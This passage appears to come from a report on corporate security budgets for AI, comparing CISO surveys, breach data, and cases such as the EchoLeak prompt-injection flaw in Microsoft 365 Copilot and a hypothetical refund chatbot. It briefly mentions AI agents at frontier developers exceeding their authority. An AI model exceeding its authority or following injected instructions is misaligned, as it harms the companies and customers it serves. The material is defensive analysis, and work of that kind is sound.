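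Securing the chatbot is still a budget decision, but the CISO may not be the one who makes it. She can pay for her analyst's 13 days out of her own budget. The engineer who would write the cap works for the head of product, and the security budget doesn't cover his time unless the two departments have arranged it. Even if the board gave the CISO another £100,000, the head of product could still put the next launch ahead of the cap. The chief executive could settle this by making the head of product responsible for what the chatbot pays out and giving the CISO the power to delay its release. The product team would lose two weeks of other work, and the head of product might object.

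## What security budgets show, and whether new money reaches AI systems

Surveys of security budgets miss work that other departments pay for, such as setting a refund cap. They are still useful for testing the claim that executives underfund security, and some also indicate how much of a budget increase goes to protecting AI systems.

IANS, which sells research and advice to chief information security officers (CISOs), runs a yearly survey with Artico Search, a firm that recruits them. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) compares the answers of 587 CISOs with those from earlier years. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the results of the 2026 survey of more than 500 security executives.

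| Year | Average growth in security budget | CISOs whose budget grew | Security's share of IT spending | Average growth in security staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | 8.6% | – |
| 2021 | 16% | 65% | 9.9% | 25% |
| 2022 | 17% | 78% | 9.9% | 31% |
| 2023 | 6% | 63% | 11.6% | 16% |
| 2024 | 8% | 62% | 11.9% | 12% |
| 2025 | 4% | 47% | 10.9% | 7% |
| 2026 | 5% | 45% | – | – |

A company whose security budget grew at the average rate every year would have had a budget about 70% larger in 2026 than in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. This suggests that leaders don't always refuse to pay for security. But most of the growth came early, and in 2026, 45% of budgets stayed flat and 10% shrank, so the median company's budget didn't grow, as Infosecurity Magazine points out. Budgets rose at 71% of companies backed by venture capital but at only 52% of publicly listed ones. A CISO's budget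 seems to depend a good deal on how much money her company has, whatever its leaders think of security.

The staffing column probably overstates how much security teams grew. Its figures compound to about 82% growth from 2021 to 2025, while budgets grew by 39%. Staff costs took up almost the same share of the budget in both years, so spending per person would have had to fall by about a fifth. More likely, small teams inflate the average, since a team of two that hires one more person grows by 50%.

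The consulting firm BCG surveyed 302 security leaders for *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) and puts budget growth in 2025 at 12%, three times the IANS figure. Exabeam, which sells security software, commissioned a survey of 750 IT decision-makers in 12 countries in December 2025. According to CFOtech's *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (2026), 95% of the organisations planned to increase their security budgets in 2026. IANS later found that 45% of the companies it surveyed had done so. The surveys covered different companies, but some of the gap may also come from planned increases that were not funded.

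### Why a share of IT spending proves little

People who think security is underfunded often cite its small share of IT spending. In the IANS series, that share fell in 2025 even though the average security budget rose. IANS attributes the fall to a rebound in other IT spending, driven by AI and cloud computing.

Suppose the retailer spends £10 million on IT, including £1 million on security. The next year it spends an extra £4 million on computing for AI products and raises the security budget to £1.1 million. Security's share falls from 10% to about 8%, although the CISO has more money. If the retailer then cancels the AI products, the share rises to almost 11% with no increase in security spending.

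Even a stable share of IT spending wouldn't show whether a security budget was adequate. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the right amount to spend on security depends on how much the company could lose and how well the available controls work. A clinic and a gravel merchant with the same IT spending could sensibly have very different security budgets. A low share may justify asking a CISO what she has left undone, but she has to answer from her list of risks.

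Security's share of the IT budget is also hard to measure. RH-ISAC, through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats, and IANS surveyed more than 200 of the industry's CISOs. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* puts security spending at 0.75% of revenue in 2025 and IT spending at 3.9%. The first figure is about 19% of the second. But Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, which covers the same survey, puts security's share of the IT budget at 5.8%. A ratio of two averages can differ from the average of companies' ratios, but a gap this large suggests that different companies answered the two questions or that a few unusual companies distorted an average.

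RH-ISAC describes the rise in security spending from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue in 2025 as modest, but it is an increase of nearly a third. The jump may partly reflect a change in who answered the survey, because most of the CISOs who expected a bigger budget in 2026 expected it to grow by only 1% to 10%.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveys organisations covered by the Union's cybersecurity law for its *NIS Investments* reports. The 2024 edition found that security's median share of IT spending had risen from 7.1% to 9% in a year, while security staff had fallen from 11.9% to 11.1% of IT staff. Both critics and defenders of executives could find support in these figures.

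### Whether teams say they have enough

In a 2024 survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, 51% of respondents said their security budgets were underfunded, up from 47% the year before. In the 2025 IANS survey, only 11% of CISOs said they had enough staff to carry out their security agenda. Another 37% said they were stretched thin, and 53% called their teams somewhat or significantly understaffed.

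Among CISOs with teams of fewer than ten people, 6% said they had enough staff, compared with 22% of those with teams of 100 or more. Small teams seem to have a harder time, but most CISOs with large teams still wanted more people. This may be because CISOs help decide how much work their teams take on, so one who hires five people and adds a new programme can be short-staffed again.

ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and that another 4.8 million were needed. Critics object that the second number is easy to mistake for a count of vacancies. It depends largely on survey respondents' views of how many workers their organisations need, including workers those organisations have no plan or money to hire. ISC2 left the estimate out of its 2025 study.

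These surveys do show that many security teams feel overworked. IANS's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026) reports that 52% of 662 CISOs no longer found the scope of their job fully manageable. Such a CISO may have trouble taking on AI security even if her budget has grown every year.

### What "AI" means in the 2026 figures

In 2025, CISOs with growing budgets mainly wanted to spend the extra money on cloud security and on identity and access management, which controls who can log in to what. A year later, AI topped the list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 69% of respondents, who could evidently choose several priorities, named AI as a priority for new budget, compared with 51% for automating security operations and 39% for identity and access management.

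The number may not mean that companies are spending more to secure their own AI systems. Lagonsin gives the category's name as "AI for security", which usually means using AI for defence. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, also links the AI money to automating security operations and improving identity and access management. Some of that money may protect the company's own AI systems, since login controls, for example, can limit what an AI agent can reach. But a CISO who wanted a tool to sort alerts could have chosen this answer without planning to test the company's chatbot.

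Respondents could name AI as a priority without having new money to spend on it. If 69% named AI and 55% had flat or smaller budgets, at least 24% were in both groups, and they could pay for AI only by spending less on something else.

The IANS survey also found that "AI security tooling" took up 3% of the average security budget. Jones reports that budgets ranged from about $1 million at the smallest companies to more than $30 million at the largest, so 3% would range from about $30,000 to more than $900,000. The coverage doesn't define "AI security tooling", and the 3% may include some spending on AI tools for cyber defence, but it excludes staff time and general security tools that help protect AI systems.

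Other surveys are just as vague about what "AI" covers. PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025) puts AI ahead of cloud security, at 36% to 34%, but doesn't separate AI tools for the security team from protection for the company's models. In the Exabeam survey, 44% gave AI and automation as a reason for larger budgets, and the same percentage said they would cut AI first if money became tight. The discussion of that result is mainly about whether AI improves security operations, so the result is weak evidence of how readily companies would stop protecting their own AI.

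The clearest exception is a survey of 517 technology leaders by Enterprise Technology Research (ETR, 2026), which reports that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top security budget priority. This is good evidence that security leaders now want to secure AI systems, but the work may not have been funded yet.

Security teams have been quick to use AI themselves. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports its sponsored survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners in *AI use in cybersecurity jumped from 50% to 78% in a year*. The increase is in the use of AI for defence.

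### New budget or money moved from other work

In September 2026, Chris Schueler, chief executive of Cyderes, which runs security operations for other businesses, said he had spent three months asking every CISO he spoke to what budget they had received to secure AI. He said none had reported any new money (Alspach, 2026, *‘Not One’ CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI*). They seemed to be expected either to pay for the work from existing budgets or to accept the risk and warn that an attack was a matter of time.

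Schueler asked about the right thing, but he didn't say how many CISOs he spoke to or how he came to speak to them. His company sells security services, and CISOs might not want to tell a vendor that they have money to spend. His claim is weak evidence on its own, but other surveys partly support it.

Nearly 90% of the CISOs in the RH-ISAC survey expected to spend more on AI-related security work, often by moving money within their budgets. According to Help Net Security, a large share reported no meaningful effect on total security spending, and only a smaller group expected AI to increase it, so much of the money was evidently not new. "AI-related" is again ambiguous, since the CISOs' concerns included data leaks through AI tools and misuse by staff, but many also used AI to detect threats and write reports.

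Pentera, which sells automated tests of companies' defences, commissioned a survey that asked much more directly about securing AI. It covered 300 security and IT leaders at US companies with at least 3,000 employees in December 2025. According to Pentera (2026), 78% said their budget for securing AI was part of a broader security category. Only 1% had a separate budget line, and 21% expected to add one within a year. The 78% figure doesn't show how much money was available for securing AI or whether it was added to the previous year's budget.

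The same survey seems to contradict Schueler. All but one of the 300 respondents said that securing AI was driving an increase in their security spending for 2026. The written summary and the chart give different figures for how many expected only to hire people, so the share who expected securing AI to increase their budget is between 78% and 85%. Only 66% expected their overall security spending to rise, so at least 12% must have expected to pay for the AI increase by spending less on something else.

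That still leaves many companies that expected a larger budget and planned to spend some of it on securing AI. Their CISOs could have truthfully told Schueler that they had received no budget to secure AI, if he meant money set aside for that purpose. If only 1% of companies have a separate budget line for it, there is about a 74% chance that none of 30 randomly chosen CISOs would have one. Timing may also matter, because Pentera's respondents were making predictions about 2026, while Schueler's were reporting what had already happened.

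A separate budget line seems to go with rising spending. In the IANS survey, AI funding had increased at about 70% of organisations that tracked it separately, compared with 42% of those that included it in the security budget and 31% of those that funded it from IT, data or innovation budgets. But a company may create the line because it has already decided to spend more, so adding one wouldn't necessarily increase funding.

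Proofpoint, which sells email and data protection, had Censuswide survey 1,600 CISOs, 100 in each of 16 countries. Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* reports that 79% were expected to manage AI-related risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. Some of that 79% may still have received more money. A CISO could agree with the statement if her AI work doubled while her budget for it rose by half, or if she had plenty of money but nobody with the right skills.

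The Proofpoint survey also covered more than attacks on a company's AI systems. A major worry was that employees would paste customer data into public chatbots. A retailer needs to prevent that, but doing so would not stop a fraudulent email from triggering a refund. About 86% of the CISOs also considered their existing controls adequate for the risks from AI, online software and modern working habits, according to TechCentral.ie. At least 65% must therefore have said both that their resources had not kept up and that their controls were adequate. They may have meant only that they were overworked.

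Together, the surveys suggest that new money for securing AI exists but is less common than the 69% in the IANS survey implies. Many companies pay for the work by doing less of something else, and whether that makes them safer depends on what they cut. Dropping an unused monitoring tool to pay for a review of a refund chatbot probably improves a company's security, but postponing patching to buy a prompt injection filter may weaken it.

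### Whether money is the main obstacle

Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals. Its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that insufficient budget ranks near the bottom of most CISOs' reasons for struggling against AI-powered threats, and that executives no longer overlook or underfund security. This appears to directly contradict Schueler and the 79% in the Proofpoint survey.

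Most of the contradiction comes from a difference in subject. Darktrace asked about defending against attackers who use AI, and its respondents could have had enough money for that but none to test their own chatbot. Darktrace, which sells AI-driven countermeasures, also says that insufficient knowledge or use of them was one of the biggest obstacles.

Pentera's survey is more relevant because it asked respondents for their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half named a lack of internal expertise, 48% named poor visibility into how their company used AI, 36% named a lack of dedicated tools, and 30% named unclear testing methods. Only 17% named limited budget. In addition, 56% said that several teams shared ownership of AI security. These results support the view that skills and divided responsibility are a larger problem than limited budget.

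But each person could choose only two barriers, so the 17% excludes companies for which money was the third-biggest problem. A lack of money may also cause some of the other barriers, since companies need it to hire specialists or buy tools that find unapproved AI applications.

ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), a technology advisory firm's survey of 201 senior security decision-makers, found that 58% considered current budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. This result and Pentera's finding that expertise was the bigger problem could both be true if many companies have too little money but would not solve the problem with money alone.

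In IANS's 2025 report, Steve Martano of Artico Search said that CISOs often had money for tools but not for more staff, which left teams too small to use the tools properly. By 2026, software had risen from 29% to 35% of the average security budget, two percentage points below staff and compensation. This suggests that a CISO who needs someone to review AI agents may find it easier to get money to buy a product than to hire a reviewer. People who blame underfunding could reasonably argue that companies are failing to fund the staff they need.

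### The interests behind the surveys

Many of these figures come from companies that would benefit if readers worried about AI. When IANS (2026) released a survey of 113 CISOs, Martano complained that most data on AI risk reflects the "supply side" of the market. He is right to be suspicious, though his own firm recruits security executives and benefits when companies want more of them.

A sponsor's interest doesn't always bias the budget figures in an obvious direction. Schueler can tell boards that nobody is funding AI security, so they should start. Darktrace can tell CISOs that money is no longer the main problem, so they should learn about and use better technology. Pentera can tell CISOs that nearly every other company is already spending more. All three messages might help sell security products or services, although they appear to contradict one another.

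The influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. SandboxAQ, a company that sells AI and security software, surveyed more than 100 security leaders. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports its finding that only 6% of organisations had a comprehensive "AI-native" security strategy. The other 94% might include a retailer that had taken some of the most useful precautions, such as reviewing its chatbot, limiting what the chatbot could access and capping refunds with ordinary code.

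Some of the published results are also careless. Pentera calls its respondents CISOs throughout, but only 19% had that title, and 43% worked in IT rather than cybersecurity. Its report says that at 85% of companies, AI was influencing plans to use fewer security products. Pentera's *AI is Spreading Faster Than Companies Can Secure it, CISO Survey Finds* (2026), the press release for the report, gives the figure as 58%, perhaps because someone reversed the digits.

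Three quarters of Pentera's respondents said they used existing security tools to protect AI, while a third said they had no technical controls for it. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% must have chosen both answers, even though they seem to contradict each other. These respondents may have taken the second answer to mean that they had no controls made specifically for AI. The survey took about eight minutes on average, so they had little time to consider the wording.

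The surveys still have some value. Pentera published its questions, method and a breakdown of job titles, which is why these problems are visible. Findings that run against a sponsor's interest also deserve some extra weight. Pentera's respondents cited a lack of expertise far more often than a lack of dedicated tools, and its report advises companies to train people before seeking new tools. However, the report also recommends more frequent testing, which Pentera sells.

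### What companies have in place

Asking companies which security controls they have avoids some of the problems with budget data, because a control counts no matter which department paid for it. In 2024 the UK government published a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. It found that 47% had no cybersecurity practices specifically for AI, and another 13% didn't know whether they had any. Ordinary passwords and patches would still have given many of these businesses some protection.

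More recent figures look better. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, the share of leaders who said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. This is the best evidence here that companies are giving AI security more attention. But the question covers any AI tool, including one that sorts security alerts, and an assessment might be anything from a month of simulated attacks to a form that the supplier fills in.

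Testing is much less common. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of organisations had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% hadn't tested their AI systems. The other 29% had done adversarial testing, the kind a red team does. The share was higher in Pentera's survey, where 52% of respondents included AI systems in the tests they paid professionals to carry out. But Pentera surveyed only large companies, and respondents might have answered yes if a general test included just a few attempts to fool a chatbot.

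Pentera also asked which AI-related threats companies included in their simulated attacks, and the list contained both prompt injection and AI-written phishing. A company that sends its accountants a fake email written by a language model can therefore say that it tests for an AI threat, even if it has never tested its refund chatbot for prompt injection.

BCG asked about particular controls for AI systems, AI agents and the accounts that software uses. Some of the results were as follows.

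| Control | In use | Being piloted |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AI governance processes | 41% | 31% |
| Monitoring and logging what AI agents do | 23% | 37% |
| Monitoring staff use of unapproved AI tools | 19% | 24% |
| Limits on what AI agents can do | 17% | 34% |
| Detecting prompt injection | 16% | 27% |

The fourth row is the closest these surveys come to measuring refund caps. It suggests that companies are more likely to have an AI policy than to have restricted what their agents can do. Those would be poor priorities for the retailer, since a written policy doesn't block a payment. The low figure for detecting prompt injection is less worrying, because a CISO may have good reasons to doubt that a filter would work.

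However, only 70 of the 302 respondents answered this question. The 17% is about 12 people, and even with a random sample of 70, its margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points. BCG's article presents several of these percentages as shares of "respondents" without mentioning the smaller group. It also reports that organisations with more controls suffered less from AI-related threats, but this compares 18 respondents with 26, so one different answer could move either group's result by about four to six points. Companies with more controls may also have been better run in general, which could explain the difference.

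Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports that customers of Cobalt, a security testing company, had fixed 38.4% of the serious flaws it found in their AI and language-model applications. That was the lowest rate for any type of system Cobalt tested. These customers had already paid for testing, so other companies may well do worse. The rate had nearly doubled in a year, which suggests that customers were learning or taking the flaws more seriously.

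Help Net Security gives three reasons so many flaws remained open. Too few people understood both AI and security, many AI projects were too new to have settled security procedures, and some flaws were in a model that only its supplier could change. A larger budget could eventually help with the first two. If a flaw was in the supplier's model, the retailer would have to wait for the supplier to fix it, but could limit what the chatbot was allowed to do in the meantime.

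## How much harm has come through AI systems

A CISO who wants to move money from patching to AI security needs some reason to think that doing so will prevent more harm. The obvious evidence is records of past breaches, which include many exploited software flaws and stolen passwords but few clear cases of anyone losing money or data because an attacker manipulated an AI model. However, the people who compile these records have rarely tried to count attacks on AI.

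### What causes breaches now

Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also sells security services, collects incident data each year from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and law enforcement. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes figures from its own investigations, and its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers those from 2025.

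| How attackers first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |

The categories don't match exactly. For example, Verizon separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone. But the leading cause in both sources is unpatched or newly discovered software flaws.

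Companies are also falling further behind in fixing them. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more to fix. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) points out that this happened even though security teams had increased their patching. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploited flaws more on this backlog than on attackers' use of AI. A CISO who takes money from patching is therefore cutting work that is already behind.

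Two of Verizon's five key findings concern AI, but neither is about attacks on a company's own AI systems. One is that criminals use AI in their attacks, mostly for familiar techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon's contributors observed used uncommon techniques. The other is that employees paste company material, most often source code, into AI services their employer hasn't approved, which can do real damage even though no attacker is involved.

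In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". The remark is about attackers who use AI, so it gives little information about how often anyone attacks a chatbot. Mandiant does mention "distillation attacks", a form of model theft that extracts a model's specialised abilities.

Neither company's main table has a row for AI because both sort breaches by how the attacker got in. If a thief used an administrator's password to copy letters from the retailer's refund chatbot, the case would be listed under stolen credentials. If a prompt injection made the chatbot pay a false refund, Verizon could count it as an incident but not as a breach, which it defines as requiring that someone obtained data without permission. These reports are therefore much better evidence that traditional threats are common than that attacks on AI are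 rare.

### What an incident costs

Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) provides an older baseline, using a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents. The typical incident cost a company less than $200,000, which was about what it spent on IT security each year and 0.4% of its annual revenue. Romanosky suggested that public concern might be excessive given such modest losses.

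Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) has newer figures from about 70,000 American insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and October 2025. Insurers had recorded losses on roughly 38,000 of them. The median loss was $83,000, but one claim in ten exceeded $920,000 and one in 40 exceeded $5 million. From 2019 to 2024 the median rose by 80%, or by nearly half after adjusting for the roughly 23% rise in consumer prices.

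These losses include the deductible, the part a company pays itself. They exclude damage that the company's policy didn't cover, which makes incidents look cheaper than they are, and claims too small for the insurer to pay anything, which has the opposite effect.

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, about 60 times the insurance median. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 breached organisations, and IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the researchers relied on interviews. IBM counts lost business, which an insurer may not cover, and its sample probably contains fewer small companies. A few very large losses also raise an average much more than a median. Verizon says its average would be in the millions too, but it doesn't publish the number, partly to keep language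 models from spreading it.

The choice between the two can change a CISO's priorities. The retailer's CISO put the chance of ransomware at 5% and its cost at £4 million, which would be among the most expensive few per cent of the American claims. The median claim from a mid-sized company was about $96,000 (£72,000). If she used the median instead, her expected loss from ransomware would fall from £200,000 a year to £3,600, below the £10,000 she expected to lose through the chatbot.

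That would be a mistake, because half of all claims cost more than the median, some of them vastly more, and an expected loss has to include those. An average of $1 million, the lowest that fits Verizon's description, would give an expected loss of about £37,500. Ransomware would still come first, but by a much smaller margin than in her original register.

### IBM's figures on attacks on AI

IBM also asked the 602 organisations about attacks on AI models and applications, and more than 20% reported one. Alston & Bird, a law firm, puts the figure at 21%, up from the 13% that IBM (2025) reported when it first studied the subject.

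Every organisation in IBM's study had already suffered a breach, so the 21% figure is weaker evidence for moving money to AI security than it looks. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year and IBM's sample is typical of them, 21% of breached companies is about 2% of all companies. The figure is also separate from IBM's headline that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", which refers to attackers who used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

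Many of the reported attacks on AI were ordinary break-ins. The most common causes, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised plug-ins, applications or interfaces between programs. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also reports that companies had similar rates of attack whether they used open-source models or a vendor's, and that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI.

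The last number is meaningful because 40% of the organisations in the study said they had such controls. About 126 of the 602 organisations reported an AI breach, and about ten of those had proper controls. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI breach, compared with 32% of those without. Some of the difference may be hindsight, because a company that has just had a breach is more likely to decide that its controls weren't good enough. Even so, the result supports the argument that basic security protects AI systems too.

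The most expensive AI incidents involved model inversion, which recovers private training data, and prompt injection. IBM puts their average costs at $6.07 million and $5.89 million. The data cover only about 126 organisations, divided among several kinds of attack, so one very costly case could change either average substantially. Some companies attribute large losses to attacks on a model's behaviour, but the averages are too uncertain to use in a budget formula.

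### EchoLeak and Salesloft Drift

People use the term "AI incident" for three kinds of case. In an attack on a model's behaviour, somebody gets the model to do or reveal something it shouldn't. In an ordinary breach of connected software, the attacker uses a stolen password or a bug, and the model may work perfectly. In the third kind, an agent exceeds its authority without an attacker, as some agents at frontier developers did in 2026. The retailer's chatbot would do this if it broke the refund rules because a customer sounded upset. A security team might never record that, since nobody broke in.

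EchoLeak was a flaw in a model's behaviour. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security announced that it had found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's work emails and files. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak private company information without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

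EchoLeak was a demonstrated flaw that caused no known loss. It showed that prompt injection can expose confidential data in a product that large companies use every day, which a CISO could reasonably have doubted in 2020. A CISO now has good reason to enter a probability above zero in the risk register, but can't estimate from EchoLeak how likely such an attack is or how much it would cost.

Customers couldn't have fixed the flaw themselves, but they could have restricted which files Copilot could search, which would have limited how much an attacker could get.

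The Salesloft Drift thefts did harm, but the thieves did not have to fool an AI model. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In August 2025 thieves copied data from those accounts using stolen tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another without a password. Google's investigators said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Several were security companies, including Zscaler and Cloudflare, which lost business contact details and the text of support requests.

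The attack depended little on Drift's AI, and the thieves could have done much the same through a calendar tool. Mandiant describes a wider pattern in which attackers break into a software supplier, steal its keys and use them to reach its customers' data. Stolen tokens often keep working after the user logs out, and using one doesn't trigger a second login check. Verizon found that outside suppliers were involved in 48% of breaches, up from about 30% a year earlier.

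A list that counted both cases as "AI incidents" might include more than 700 victims, none of whom lost anything because a model misbehaved. A CISO who read it might buy a prompt injection filter, which would have done nothing about the stolen tokens. It would have been more useful to find out which outside products could read the company's customer records and disconnect any that didn't need that access. This is traditional security work, but companies will need to do more of it as they connect more chatbots to their records.

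Some cases are harder to classify. Mandiant found malware that used AI tools already installed on the infected computer to look for configuration files. The break-in was ordinary, and the AI tools followed their instructions, but those instructions came from the attacker.

### What practitioners had seen by 2022

The survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* asked 139 people who worked with AI whether they had ever encountered a "circumvention" of an AI-based system. It is now mainly of historical interest because it was done before companies began connecting chatbots to their payment systems, but it still gives one of the few estimates of attacks on AI that never reached the news.

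Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then asked them to describe what had happened, and most of the answers described something else or were too vague to classify.

| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
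| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

Even these five accounts are doubtful. Two respondents described image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One described people gaming a system used in job searches, and another gave only a vague account of retrained models producing false outputs. In the clearest case, employees of a partner company who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. This was data poisoning, but a security team looking for hackers might well have missed it.

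Excluding the two vehicle cases, 2% of participants had seen an attack on machine learning. If all nine unclear answers also described attacks, the share would be 10%. The researchers thought they might have undercounted attacks, partly because up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience.

The participants also mentioned relevant events elsewhere in the questionnaire. One had watched users submit different comments to learn what would trigger an abuse filter, then share what they found with others. Another suspected something like poisoning when a malware detector got worse, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Asking people what they have seen will therefore miss some attacks that look like ordinary use and count some ordinary faults as attacks.

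### Few attacks or few people looking

Suppose attackers successfully target the AI systems of 5% of companies each year, but the victims notice only one attack in ten. Among 1,000 companies, 50 would be victims and five would know it. The recorded rate would be 0.5%, and a sensible reader might conclude that the problem was negligible. The records would be the same if attackers had succeeded at only five companies and all five had noticed.

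| Companies attacked in a year | Attacks noticed | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | 0.5% |
| 1% | One in two | 0.5% |
| 5% | One in ten | 0.5% |
| 50% | One in 100 | 0.5% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for attacks on AI, but companies miss many ordinary intrusions, even though they have far better tools for detecting them. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in only 52% of cases. They learned of it from an outside party in 34% and from the attackers in 14%. Intruders who used one very stealthy backdoor stayed for an average of 393 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days.

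Attacks on models are probably harder to notice. Mink and colleagues interviewed model builders and found that none of them monitored their models for attacks. An outsider is also less likely to warn the retailer, because a false refund looks real to everyone except the recipient.

Researchers who have looked closely have found attacks missing from the public records, such as the evasive phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. This supports the idea that too few people are looking, but the pages were crude, which supports CISOs who aren't worried.

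The rise in IBM's figures is just as ambiguous. In 2025, 13% of the organisations reported an AI breach and another 8% weren't sure whether they had suffered one, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. Together they make up 21%, the same share that reported a breach in 2026. In principle, the whole increase could have come from companies getting better at recognising attacks, or equally from attackers finding more AI systems to target.

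In the survey of 139 practitioners, people who had encountered a circumvention worked at organisations with more protective measures. The attacks may have persuaded their employers to add protection, or those employers may already have been watching more carefully and so noticed more attacks.

Some kinds of harm are hard to hide. Ransomware gangs contact their victims because they want to be paid, so if criminals often extorted companies by attacking their models, more companies would have received demands. Large thefts of money also show up in the accounts, even if nobody knows the cause. The retailer might overlook 20 false refunds of £40, but its finance department would probably notice £500,000 missing. Stolen data is harder to notice because the company still has its own copy. Undetected attacks on AI are therefore more likely to be small frauds or data leaks than disasters.

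Surveys can also overstate the problem. If five of 1,000 companies had noticed an attack and 2% of the rest wrongly reported one, the survey would find about 25 victims, 20 of them mistaken. Public records may therefore undercount attacks on AI while a vendor's survey overcounts them.

This uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose 0.5% of retailers with refund chatbots report a successful attack each year, and each attack costs £50,000. The expected loss is £250 a year if victims notice every attack, and £2,500 if they notice one in ten. A refund cap that costs £4,000 of an engineer's time and prevents nearly all the loss would pay for itself in 16 years in the first case and in less than two in the second. The retailer would have little reason in either case to take money from its defences against ransomware, from which it expects to lose at least £37,500.

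But if the 0.5% refers to all retailers and only one in ten has such a chatbot, the rate among those that do is ten times higher. The expected loss is then £2,500 if victims notice every attack and £25,000 if they notice one in ten. The cap is worth building in both cases, and securing the chatbot begins to compete with ransomware defence for budget. A CISO should therefore ask how many of the companies in a survey had an AI system that could be attacked.

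The breach records are also somewhat old. The data from Verizon and Mandiant ends in 2025, and IBM's ends in February 2026, so they cover little of the period in which companies have let AI agents act on their own. A low count of breaches through AI systems in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the risk from a payment agent that went live last month.

The retailer can learn more from its own emails than from any of these reports. An analyst could pick 300 refund requests at random and read all the text, including any that is hidden. If she found no attempted injections, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all refund requests contained one. With 50,000 requests a year, there could still be nearly 500 attempts, so she should also check the largest refunds and any customers who get repeated refunds.

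## Security at the companies that build frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models. They employ many of the people who understand those models best, and investors have given them billions of dollars. They can't easily say, as the retailer could, that they have no specialist to secure their AI and little money to hire one. If they also leave security until late, a lack of money and knowledge explains less of the delay than it seems to.

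The comparison is imperfect because the retailer has to stop fraudsters, while a frontier developer may have to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. The developer also has more to lose. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, hold the results of its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without paying for the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

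### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what it would take to stop different kinds of attacker from stealing weights. Sella Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier companies. According to Irregular's notice of the study, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, is a co-author. Irregular tests AI models, so it benefits if developers take weight security seriously.

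The study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and lists the minimum measures for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
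| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Tight control of who can reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

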